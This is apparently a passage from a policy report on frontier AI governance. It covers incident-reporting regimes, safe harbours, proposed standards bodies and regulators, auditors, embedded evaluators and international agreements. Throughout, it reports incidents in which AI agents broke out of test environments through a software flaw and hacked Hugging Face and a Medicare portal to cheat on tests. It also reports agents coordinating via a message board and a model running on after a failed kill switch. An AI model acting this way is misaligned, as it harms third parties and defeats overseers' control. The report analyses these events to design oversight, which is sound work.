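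After an intrusion in 2027, a developer could have to report to the EU and several US states, while the victim reported to its own cybersecurity and data-protection authorities. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident. They are meant to help policymakers compare incidents, identify high-risk systems, and assess risks and effects on people and the planet. The framework could standardise the reporting form, but each country would still decide who must complete it, by when, and what to do with the answers. An international registry would need a similar set of common criteria.

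The EU has begun to use the OECD framework for other kinds of AI. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) on reporting incidents with high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medicine, is meant to match the framework where possible. It expressly excludes the reports that frontier developers must make under Article 55. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* notes that the main duties for high-risk systems have moved to December 2027 and August 2028. Frontier developers already have a reporting form, because the Commission has published a separate template for the most powerful models, but it is not a shared form.

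A shared form could also carry over the wrong assumptions. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the Commission's draft for assuming that one system causes one incident at one time. It dates from January, six months before about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face. A form for frontier developers would have to record how many agents took part, how they communicated, and which earlier events belonged to the same chain.

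Sending one report to several authorities is a separate problem. Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* describes the single platform through which manufacturers have reported under the Cyber Resilience Act since September. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a broader single entry point, run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, for reports under several laws, including NIS2 and the data-protection rules. The proposal did not cover reports under the AI Act. California's law lets the state accept federal reporting rules in place of its own if they are at least as strict.

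Deadlines still differ even with shared forms, but staged reporting makes the difference easier to manage. The Frontier Model Forum objects to deadlines that assume a company has already found the root cause, because hurried explanations may be wrong. NIS2 avoids this problem by requiring only a brief warning at first. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) notes that the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems also allow an incomplete first report. A developer could send every authority the same short warning within a day and later add what each one requires.

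### Protection for those who report

In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, Buie-Moltz (2026) quotes Timothy Laseter of the University of Virginia's Darden business school, who fears that companies will hide problems if reporting them automatically leads to punishment or a shutdown. His colleague Chris Parker compares the situation to product recalls, in which a manufacturer sometimes finds a defect that neither customers nor regulators could have seen.

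The events of 2026 make the fear plausible. Anthropic searched its own records, published what it found, and may now face formal EU proceedings. Subpoenas and a lawsuit followed OpenAI's disclosure. But Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement, so OpenAI might not have been able to keep its role secret for long. Anthropic had more choice about whether to disclose, since the two victims it managed to reach had noticed nothing.

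GovAI recommends pilot schemes for *safe harbours*, which protect companies that report early and candidly. Existing law offers several models. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Code and the Commission's template do not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but this does not stop a regulator from using its contents. NIS2 provides that notification alone does not increase a company's liability. CIRCIA goes furthest, because it generally bars authorities from basing enforcement on information they have only from the report, though they can still act on evidence they find elsewhere.

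CIRCIA's rule is the best of these approaches for frontier AI because it protects the act of reporting without excusing a careless test, and it gives no protection to companies that don't report. Lawmakers could also limit the protection to companies that report on time. Under that limit, OpenAI would have lost protection for the Medicare incident well before it sent its email.

Employees may know about an incident that their company has not reported. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous AI Office inbox for people who work with the developers of general-purpose models. Companies that build products on such a model can complain through a separate channel. Anyone can use the general complaints tool, but it does not cover the duties of model developers. A company such as Hugging Face has no obvious channel to use if it is neither an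 insider nor a customer of the developer whose agents attacked it. The Code partly fills this gap by requiring signatories to let third parties report incidents to them, but this helps only if the victim can tell whose agent it was.

### Telling the public or only other developers

Developers can also warn one another in confidence. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The participants are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share information about flaws in models and safeguards, threats of unauthorised access to models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, such as better tests or monitoring. The Forum said in its slides for the May workshop that it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

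Confidentiality lets a company describe an unrepaired flaw without helping criminals exploit it. Companies can also speak more freely if competitors are not allowed to use the information commercially. The Forum says that the first year of sharing led to concrete improvements at its members, but it gives no examples, so outsiders cannot judge how large they were. The Forum hopes to admit more developers and is exploring ways to share information with governments.

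The agreement's scope also leaves out some of what mattered in 2026. It covers an agent's newly discovered hacking ability as a dangerous ability, but a misunderstanding with a supplier about an internet connection fits none of the three categories well, even though another developer would want to check for the same problem in its own tests. Governments, victims and independent researchers are outside the agreement for now.

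Anthropic and OpenAI had both belonged to the Forum for more than a year when the agents attacked Hugging Face, but it was OpenAI's public announcement that prompted Anthropic's search. This does not prove that confidential sharing failed, because OpenAI could not have shared an incident it had not yet recognised. But the announcement reached everyone at once, including AI developers outside the Forum and companies that might have been attacked without knowing it. Arnold and Llerena add that outside experts, and even employees of competing developers, quickly used the published facts to work out what was still missing.

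The choice between publishing and withholding information about an incident is mostly a matter of timing and detail. OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in third-party software, and publishing the technical details before a fix was available could have helped attackers. Knowing that agents would leave a test environment and break into another company to cheat on the test was much less useful to attackers, and every developer running similar tests needed that information immediately.

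## Who should write the standards and check compliance

A duty to contain agents or report incidents achieves little if only the developer knows whether it complied. Someone else has to check, and someone has to pay for it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, the chief executive of Anthropic and the head of Google DeepMind each proposed an outside body to check compliance. They disagreed most about whether that body should be able to stop a release.

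### Three plans from before the news

OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June. Under the proposal, Congress would turn what California, New York and Illinois require into national law, then override state laws on the same risks. CAISI, the NIST centre since renamed CAISSI, would become a permanent institution. Once it had the staff and equipment, the most capable models would have to undergo its tests before release. It could recommend safeguards but not block a model. The developer would decide whether to release the model and would publish the findings along with its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

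*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a provision-by-provision critique for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, argues that a test hardly restricts developers if the tester cannot refuse permission. The deadline makes this worse. Permission is automatic if CAISI misses it, so the requirement is weakest when CAISI has the most work. A bill in the House implied funding of about $100 million a year. Khan expects a shortage of experts, whom the companies can pay more, to be a bigger problem than a shortage of computing power. She would either match the funding to the number of evaluations or give CAISI a limited extension when it misses a deadline. She also sees a legitimate reason for OpenAI's choice, which is to avoid putting a single government censor between a company and its customers.

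Khan's more fundamental objection is that nobody has an agreed way to measure loss of control, or how close AI systems are to building their own successors. The blueprint would have CAISI develop these measures with the companies it will assess, using data they supply. Whoever defines the benchmark largely decides what counts as dangerous, regardless of the statute's wording. A veto would not solve this problem, since an agency without a reliable test would not know when to use it. Khan also warns that Congress can displace state laws in a day, but the test methods and qualified assessors will take years, so there might be no working rules in between.

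Eight days later, Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave a different answer on the veto. He proposed a federal agency, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that could block a model that failed its tests or reverse a release.

On 14 July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published his plan for a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. According to the South African technology site TechCentral, developers would fund the body, but independent technical experts would hold most of the seats on its board. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them to enter the US market, whatever its country of origin. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues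 call to action on AI safety* adds that the body would test for national security risks together with federal agencies and the US national laboratories. The body would also "encourage" developers to secure their own systems, vet key staff and spend enough on safety research.

OpenAI's and Amodei's plans appeared more than a month before the Hugging Face breach. Hassabis published his the day after the breach ended, but two days before Hugging Face announced it, so none of the three plans was a response to it. All of them put the main check at release. A review 30 days before release would have come too late for agents that escaped during a test, and would not have covered a research prototype that OpenAI did not plan to sell. OpenAI's blueprint also limits incident reports to "deployed models". Its one provision that might have helped would have outside assessors periodically examine how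 a developer uses models internally and how well it monitors them.

### Voluntary access and a sudden ban

The White House had chosen a lighter arrangement at the start of June, when an executive order on advanced AI invited developers to give the government access to models before release. Access was voluntary, and the order created no licensing requirement. ITPro reports that officials pushed for a month of testing time.

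Later that month the government stopped a release anyway. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls days after their launch because researchers at Amazon had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was but had to switch off both models worldwide overnight. It restored access two weeks later, after negotiations that it said had no rules or protocol.

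The United States already has an authority that can halt a frontier model, but it has no published test for doing so, and the export-control power it used was designed for physical goods. This probably explains some of the industry's enthusiasm for a standards body, since a company that has lost its main product overnight has good reason to prefer an examiner with a known procedure. But as TechCentral points out, Hassabis's plan would leave the export-control power in place, so a model could pass every test and still be subject to it.

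### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its four commitments are layered, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A company first sets up internal controls to monitor its models during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the controls work, and then an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

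Unlike the summer's plans, the accord clearly reflects the incidents. It covers training, and companies promise that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Keeping that promise would address the problem more directly than any test before release.

Nothing in the accord makes the companies keep to it. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it imposes no penalties, puts no agency in charge and sets up no certification. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor or testing method. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, and the text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety,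 signed the accord and praised it. That was easy for him because each company still decides what its controls contain and who audits them.

In the libertarian Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but thinks that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. In a later commentary, *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Cato says that nobody knows which agency judges whether a company has kept its commitments, or at what point it has broken them. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's task force on super intelligence, has said that the government would probably use export controls again against a company that does not "cooperate". Cato suspects that such threats turn voluntary agreements into forced ones, and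 fears that a future administration could use the same powers against a model whose political views it dislikes.

Cato makes this argument to protect companies, but it should also worry their critics. Without a definition of a breach, no company can prove that it complies, and careless ones can still claim to. An existing law might provide some of the enforcement, since the FTC could accuse a signatory of deceiving its customers if it promised external audits and then held none.

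| Design | Who writes the rules | Who tests | Who pays | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's blueprint** (2 June) | Congress; CAISI and developers work out the test methods | CAISI, plus outside assessors | Taxpayers for CAISI, developers for their audits | Nobody; CAISI recommends |
| **Executive order** (June) | The White House | The government, if the developer agrees | Taxpayers | Nobody under the order; the Commerce Department used export controls |
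| **Amodei's agency** (10 June) | Congress and the agency | The agency oversees the tests | Presumably taxpayers | The agency |
| **Hassabis's body** (14 July) | The body, with a mostly independent board | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Developers | Nobody at first; later a failed test would keep a model off the US market |
| **White House accord** (29 September) | Each company; signatories also discuss common practices | The company, then an auditor | The company | The company |

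### Industry bodies in America and Europe

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to launch it without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

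The companies had wanted the government to take part. According to 李's Chinese summary of the report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, the White House had considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order for it. The effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new oversight. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

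SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, and specify how developers should carry out their existing promises. It would also decide who is qualified to audit developers. Whether it would run its own tests is undecided. People in the industry doubt whether CAISI has the expertise and money for the work, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be among the first companies SAFA assesses. One candidate for chief executive is Sriram Krishnan, who told the Financial Times while he was a White House adviser that "there will not be an FDA for AI".

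*Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports a more modest request in Europe, where Google DeepMind and Anthropic want quickly evolving industry practices alongside government oversight, partly to prevent a "race to the bottom". EU law already allows for this. The AI Act lets a provider demonstrate compliance by following a European standard, once one exists, and companies take part in the committees that write such standards. The AI Office still enforces the underlying duty, and the Commission can decline to give a weak standard this legal effect, a power nobody would have over SAFA.

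### What FINRA would lose without the government

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes SAFA as modelled on FINRA, as Hassabis's plan was, but SAFA would have less power over its members. FINRA can discipline stockbrokers because federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to it. A firm that FINRA expels generally has to stop doing that business, whereas a developer that left SAFA could go on releasing models.

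FINRA also relies on supervision by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It normally needs the SEC's approval to change a rule, and the SEC can amend FINRA's rules itself. Brokers can also appeal to the SEC against a penalty. This supervision limits how far the industry can shape the rules in its own favour. It also gives FINRA some protection from antitrust law, which courts have held does not apply to joint industry conduct that the SEC closely supervises. Competing AI developers that agreed on standards without a supervisor would lack this protection. Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver, but Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

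The second phase of Hassabis's original plan comes closer to FINRA, because a model would have to pass the tests to enter the American market. But Congress would probably have to create that phase. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a broker before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body cannot exercise that much government power on its own. A private AI body that could bar a model would face the same legal challenge, so it would need a public agency with the time and knowledge to review its decisions.

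An AI body would also depend more on each member's money than FINRA does. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and most of them could individually leave without much effect on its budget. If five developers paid equal shares for an AI body, each would supply a fifth of its income. If contributions were voluntary, a developer could quietly object to a test by withholding its money. A fee fixed by law would reduce that risk.

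FINRA's record also shows how limits on an overseer's authority can leave fraud undetected. Bernard Madoff's brokerage was a member of FINRA and its predecessor for decades. He ran his fraud through an investment advisory business that FINRA had no authority to inspect, though FINRA's own review found that its examiners had missed some signs within their reach. An AI body that could examine only models on their way to release would likewise be unable to check what a developer uses internally.

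Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in TechCentral that international financial standards worked because there were penalties for ignoring them. When compliance is voluntary, he writes, "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". He later wrote a Brookings article titled *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*.

### What aviation regulators leave to manufacturers

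Amodei's model has the legal force that SAFA lacks. The FAA must approve an airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers, and it can ground an aircraft that turns out to be dangerous. But Congress has long allowed the FAA to delegate checks, and at large manufacturers, employees paid by the company do much of this work on the agency's behalf.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows how this can fail. Boeing added software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. During development it gave the software more power and let it act at lower speeds, but did not fully inform the FAA officials who needed to know. By then the agency had delegated most of the certification work to Boeing. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The FAA had the power to ground the aircraft after the first crash, but did so only after the second, when China, the EU and others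 already had. Congress tightened the rules on delegation in 2020.

An AI agency would probably have to delegate even more. Most people who know how to test a frontier model work for the companies, and Khan expects a public evaluator to hire from them and lose staff to them. The agency would also have a less precise standard for judging safety. The FAA's guidance treats a catastrophic failure as acceptably unlikely at about one in a billion flight hours, and engineers can estimate failure rates for many parts. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for the chance that an agent will leave its test environment. Without one, a company employee and a government inspector could reach opposite but defensible conclusions from the same evidence.

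The rules for test flights fit the 2026 incidents better than the part of aviation law that Amodei borrowed. A prototype needs an experimental certificate from the FAA before it flies, and pilots must normally test it over open water or thinly populated areas, away from busy air traffic. The AI equivalent would be a permit for dangerous tests, with conditions on internet access and monitoring. OpenAI and Anthropic would have needed one before they told their agents to break into any system. Such permits might be easier to administer than permission to release a model, because an inspector can check containment directly.

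### How electricity standards became law

The North American power industry tried voluntary standards for almost four decades. After a blackout in the north-east in 1965, utilities set up the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which wrote rules for keeping the grid stable but could not punish anyone for ignoring them. On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees while faulty software kept operators from noticing, and the failure spread, cutting power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators from both countries found that utilities had violated NERC's rules and recommended making them compulsory.

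Congress did so in 2005, and the first standards became binding in the United States in June 2007. The industry still drafts them through NERC, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission must approve each one. The commission can reject a draft or order NERC to address a problem, but it cannot write the standard itself. NERC and its regional partners audit the companies, and the law allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, the same maximum as in the federal AI draft of June 2026. Electricity customers fund the system through their bills, under a budget that the commission approves, so a utility cannot punish NERC by withholding money.

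This is the best precedent for starting with voluntary standards. NERC had decades of written rules, so Congress could give them legal force without inventing them. The ten practices from the US agencies or a text from SAFA could serve the same purpose. But the voluntary rules did not prevent the 2003 blackout, and it took almost four more years to make them binding. The White House accord states that codification may one day make sense, and the power industry was in that same position before 2003.

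Utilities also had a stronger reason to cooperate than AI developers have. They share one grid, so one utility's mistake can cut off another's customers. By contrast, Google's models kept working when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Google may have suffered from the damage to the industry's reputation, but that is a weaker incentive to cooperate than the risk of a blackout.

### Who hires the auditor

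Every recent American plan relies on auditors to some degree. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors and sees a giant loophole in the White House accord. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so she would benefit if the law required accreditation, but the accord does leave the question open.

Illinois has gone furthest among the states with SB 315, which requires an independent audit every year. OpenAI's blueprint, which cites the Illinois law as one of its models, describes how a developer could hire an outside party each year to check whether it follows the safety requirements, including its own framework, internal controls and governance. Khan objects that the company pays its own examiner. She adds that outsiders would not learn from the audit whether the company's public report is complete or whether its redactions are justified. An auditor could also find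 that a company follows its framework perfectly and have no grounds to object that the framework is weak.

Two Californian bills from 2025 were meant to regulate auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the attorney general license private organisations to certify AI systems. Certification would have been voluntary, but a certified developer would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by its system. The developer would have chosen and paid the certifier. Similarly, before the financial crisis of 2008, banks could take their mortgage securities to the credit rating agency most likely to rate them highly. The attorney general could have withdrawn a lax certifier's licence, but would probably have recognised the laxity only after an accident.

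AB 1405, a narrower proposal, would have set up a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. It would not have required developers to undergo audits, and a bad finding would have had no automatic consequence for them. A register makes it easier to see who is conducting audits and to trace complaints, but registration alone does not show that an auditor is competent.

The rules for financial auditing answer Desai's question more completely. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. The act made a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, responsible for hiring a listed company's auditor. It also created a board, funded mainly by fees on listed companies, that inspects audit firms and can bar them from auditing those companies. The accord already provides for an independent board committee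 that receives the auditor's reports. If that committee also chose the auditor, the managers who want to release a model would have less influence over the person checking it.

An auditor also needs evidence. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that even under the FRONTIER Act, oversight would begin too late unless it is backed by records made at the time and truly independent verification. The Hugging Face case supports his argument, because the first useful records dated from May but the investigation did not begin until July. An annual audit in June could have found those records, but only if OpenAI had kept them and the auditor had checked messages between agents.

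Khan suggests doing without private auditors for now. The US government uses private assessors to check cloud services because there are too many for it to examine itself. She argues that public employees could assess frontier developers because there are only about five, and that these employees would not depend on the developers for fees. She concedes that a mixed system may become necessary as models and internal uses multiply. Public and private assessors would compete for the same few experts, so neither choice solves the shortage of expertise.

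| Arrangement | What the examiner sees | Who chooses and pays | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Annual audit in OpenAI's blueprint** | Compliance with the law and the developer's framework | The developer | Unspecified "enforceable consequences" for breaking the rules |
| **SB 813, as introduced** | What the licensed certifier's rules require | The developer | No certificate, and so no added defence in court |
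| **AB 1405** | Whatever the audit contract allows | Whoever orders the audit | Nothing for the developer; people can report a bad auditor |
| **White House accord** | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work | The developer | The board committee sees to repairs |
| **Anthropic's embedded evaluators** | Permanent access like an employee's | Anthropic invites them | No public commitment to a veto |

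### Evaluators inside the company

In September Amodei proposed putting *embedded evaluators* inside frontier developers. Anthropic committed to the idea without waiting for the others and promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. They would not have to rely on the company's reports, and they could observe a model during training, before release testing begins.

The investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach shows the value of a permanent outside evaluator. The three outside investigators had six days, and OpenAI asked them to analyse a single week of activity. An evaluator who had been there since May might have come across the agents' message board by accident. But some of OpenAI's own staff did notice that activity, while the managers who later needed to understand it did not. An outsider with the same access could also have noticed it without those managers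 finding out. The evaluator would need to be able to report directly to the board or a regulator, and would need a contract that does not let the company end the arrangement over unfavourable findings.

Bank supervisors have used a stricter version for years. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal regulator, stations examiners permanently at the largest American banks. The banks pay for them through compulsory fees, but the regulator employs them and can order a bank to change its conduct. But JPMorgan Chase still lost more than $6 billion in 2012 on trades that its London office had built up while examiners were stationed at the bank. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had left important data out of its reports and that the examiners had not pressed for it. Embedded AI evaluators would therefore be more useful if they could read the logs directly instead of waiting for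 summaries.

Elon Musk suggested that competing developers test one another's models before release. Rivals have the necessary skills and a motive to look for faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them. The company under test would have to show its most valuable product to a competitor. If both companies had power over each other's releases, they might go easy on each other.

California may give outside monitors legal backing. In November it unveiled proposals for independent monitors in AI laboratories and for emergency shutdowns, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Both are needed, because a monitor who sees an agent escaping needs somebody who can act within minutes. During an incident on 20 September, an automated kill switch failed and the model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it manually, according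 to Fladgate. A state with the power to order a shutdown would therefore also have to make developers prove that they can carry one out.

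## Standards across borders

If California's proposed monitors had been at OpenAI in June, they might have seen an agent enter the Medicare portal on an Australian government server. But the monitors would have answered to California, and the Australian government had no right to read the agent's logs or order a shutdown. A national standard protects people abroad only if the country where the agents run decides that it should.

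Countries can partly get round this by regulating any company that wants to do business there, wherever it trains its models, as the EU's AI Act and Australia's planned law both do. A developer that moved its data centres to a country without safety rules would gain little if it still wanted European customers. But such laws are less effective before a model goes on sale, so a developer could run its riskiest tests where the rules are weakest and meet stricter ones only at release.

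None of the 2026 incidents is known to have involved a developer relocating to avoid stricter rules. Frontier training depends on very large data centres and scarce specialists, which a company cannot move quickly. The possibility of relocation may matter more for its effect on legislators, who are reluctant to burden their own companies if foreign competitors would escape the same rules. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it stopped promising to pause alone.

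At the G7 summit in France in June, before the Hugging Face breach, Sam Altman of OpenAI called for an international forum where countries could draw up rules for AI, according to SecurityWeek. President Emmanuel Macron also urged the wealthy democracies to regulate advanced AI together. American limits on foreigners' use of Anthropic's newest models overshadowed both appeals.

### The scientists' letter

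On 13 October, more than 400 scientists published an open letter on AI containment. Arab 48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026) gave the number of signatories as 406 the next day, while dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* gives 463, from 34 countries. The signatories include the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, told BetaKit, a Canadian technology publication, that the group drafted the letter after talking with people in AI and security.

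The letter makes three demands, which dpa-AFX reproduces:

- Organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyber attacks should immediately adopt "high-assurance containment systems". At first they should *air-gap* these models by default, meaning that they isolate them from outside networks.
- Governments and experts should help set up an international body to standardise safer ways of giving models more access, including access to the internet. The body would also record and track containment failures.
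- Developers must report security incidents involving containment failure to this body, which would eventually make them public.

The first demand needs no international body, because any developer can disconnect a machine today. Disconnection would probably have prevented the intrusions by Anthropic's and AISI's agents, which had an open connection. It would also have stopped the agent in the Medicare portal, but that agent was looking for public spending data online and could not have done its assignment without a connection. A model that can hack is usually the same model that does research and writes software, so a strict air gap would make it much less useful. The second demand matters because developers will want to reconnect their models and have no agreed standard for doing so safely.

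CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that the letter also calls for independent oversight because voluntary commitments are not enough. But the three demands do not give the body inspectors or the power to impose penalties. The "must" in the third demand would be binding only if governments wrote the duty into their own laws.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He argues that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks. The letter partly supports his explanation, calling some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" (quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*). Someone who shares his view can still support a containment standard, since engineers routinely use standards to prevent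 known failures. The view gives less support to requiring an air gap for every capable model, because a company that had checked its connections might not need one.

Toby Walsh, an Australian signatory, compared the proposed registry to the study of air accidents, from which the whole industry learns. He added that countries can cooperate on reporting without adopting a single regulatory system, as they already do in aviation. Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the country where an accident happens normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed, built and registered the aircraft may send representatives, even if their aviation laws differ. A similar rule would have let Australia lead the inquiry into the Medicare breach with American officials taking part. It would also have had to give the Australians access to OpenAI's records, whereas aviation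 investigators can often work from wreckage and a flight recorder instead.

### Canada's technology stability board

A month before the letter, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney had called for a global "technology stability" body in an interview with Bloomberg, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). His AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed it with G7 counterparts on 22 September. Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reports that the body would evaluate models before release to check that they work as intended. According to BetaKit, its functions would also include incident reporting.

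The model is the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up in 2009, after the financial crisis. It monitors the world's financial system and recommends rules, but it does not inspect banks and cannot force a country to act. Its members, which include the United States and China, promise to carry out agreed standards through their own regulators and to let other members review their progress.

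Canada's board would test AI models, which resembles inspecting banks, something the body it is modelled on does not do. For this it would need its own experts and computers, and access to the developers' most valuable products. If it only made recommendations, it would need national regulators to apply them, and few countries have a regulator for frontier AI. CFG's *Policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit Paris*, a brief for the summit of February 2025, had already advised governments to create national bodies to implement international safety standards. Without such bodies, a stability board for AI could address its recommendations only to the developers.

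Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, warned against letting a few Silicon Valley companies set the standards and "pull up the ladder behind them". He was criticising Dario Amodei's request for looser antitrust rules, but the warning also applies to an international board that depends on the largest developers' expertise. Financial regulators, by contrast, can draw on the large expert staffs of central banks.

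On 3 December Solomon said the board had become more urgent. Asked whether it would definitely exist, he said only that Canada was working with its allies (Global News, *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*, 2026).

### The Paris call

Governments and companies have signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, which puts it further along than Canada's board. Macron convened about 50 participants on 9 November, some by video. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı* (2026) lists six states among the signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The ten companies that signed are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Civil-society groups such as Bengio's LawZero also signed.

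BetaKit notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Leaders from Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone took part, as did US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but their countries are missing from the list in Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The EU had no official representative there. The two developers whose agents caused most of the known incidents signed, even though their home country's government did not.

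ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that all signatories promised to work towards a common framework for evaluating and managing risks, with attention to cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They promised to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. They will also improve early warnings and reports of serious incidents, and study whether to create a special mechanism for international cooperation.

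Developers promise to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks, to let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and to be able to shut them down. Governments promise secure channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. The promise on liability could most help victims like Services Australia, which would currently have to work out which country's courts to use.

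The public repository may also be useful, because researchers could compare how different institutes tested the same model. Several other promises repeat duties that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft already have in the EU under the AI Act. The call adds more in countries outside the EU, such as Canada and Norway, if the companies keep their promises there.

Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the Élysée's communiqué gives no timetable and no sanctions. A signatory that breaks its promise risks embarrassment, and the call does not specify who would judge a breach. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants to make AI a priority when his country chairs the G20 in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment but said states could supervise models in different ways.

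China was among the 58 countries that signed the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The United States and the United Kingdom refused. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* quotes the British explanation that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided hard questions about national security. The 2026 call addresses some of that criticism by specifying tests, reports and shutdown mechanisms, but far fewer states have signed it.

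More may join, because the call remains open. In 2018 Macron launched a similar declaration by states and companies, the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which the United States joined in 2021. The group behind the Paris Call has since tried to apply its experience to attacks that use AI, in the Paris Peace Forum's *Forging global cooperation on AI risks* (2025).

### Four degrees of alignment

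Governments can align their rules to different degrees. With *shared terms*, they define words such as "serious incident" the same way. With *shared tests*, they also measure models the same way, though each may draw its own conclusions. Under *mutual recognition*, compliance shown to one country's authority counts in another. *One binding rule* would put every developer under the same legal duty, whoever enforces it.

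The oldest agreement, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), does little to establish shared terms. The UK government published it and both the United States and China supported it, but it says that countries may classify risks according to "national circumstances". The OECD's framework for describing incidents is a more practical attempt at shared terms.

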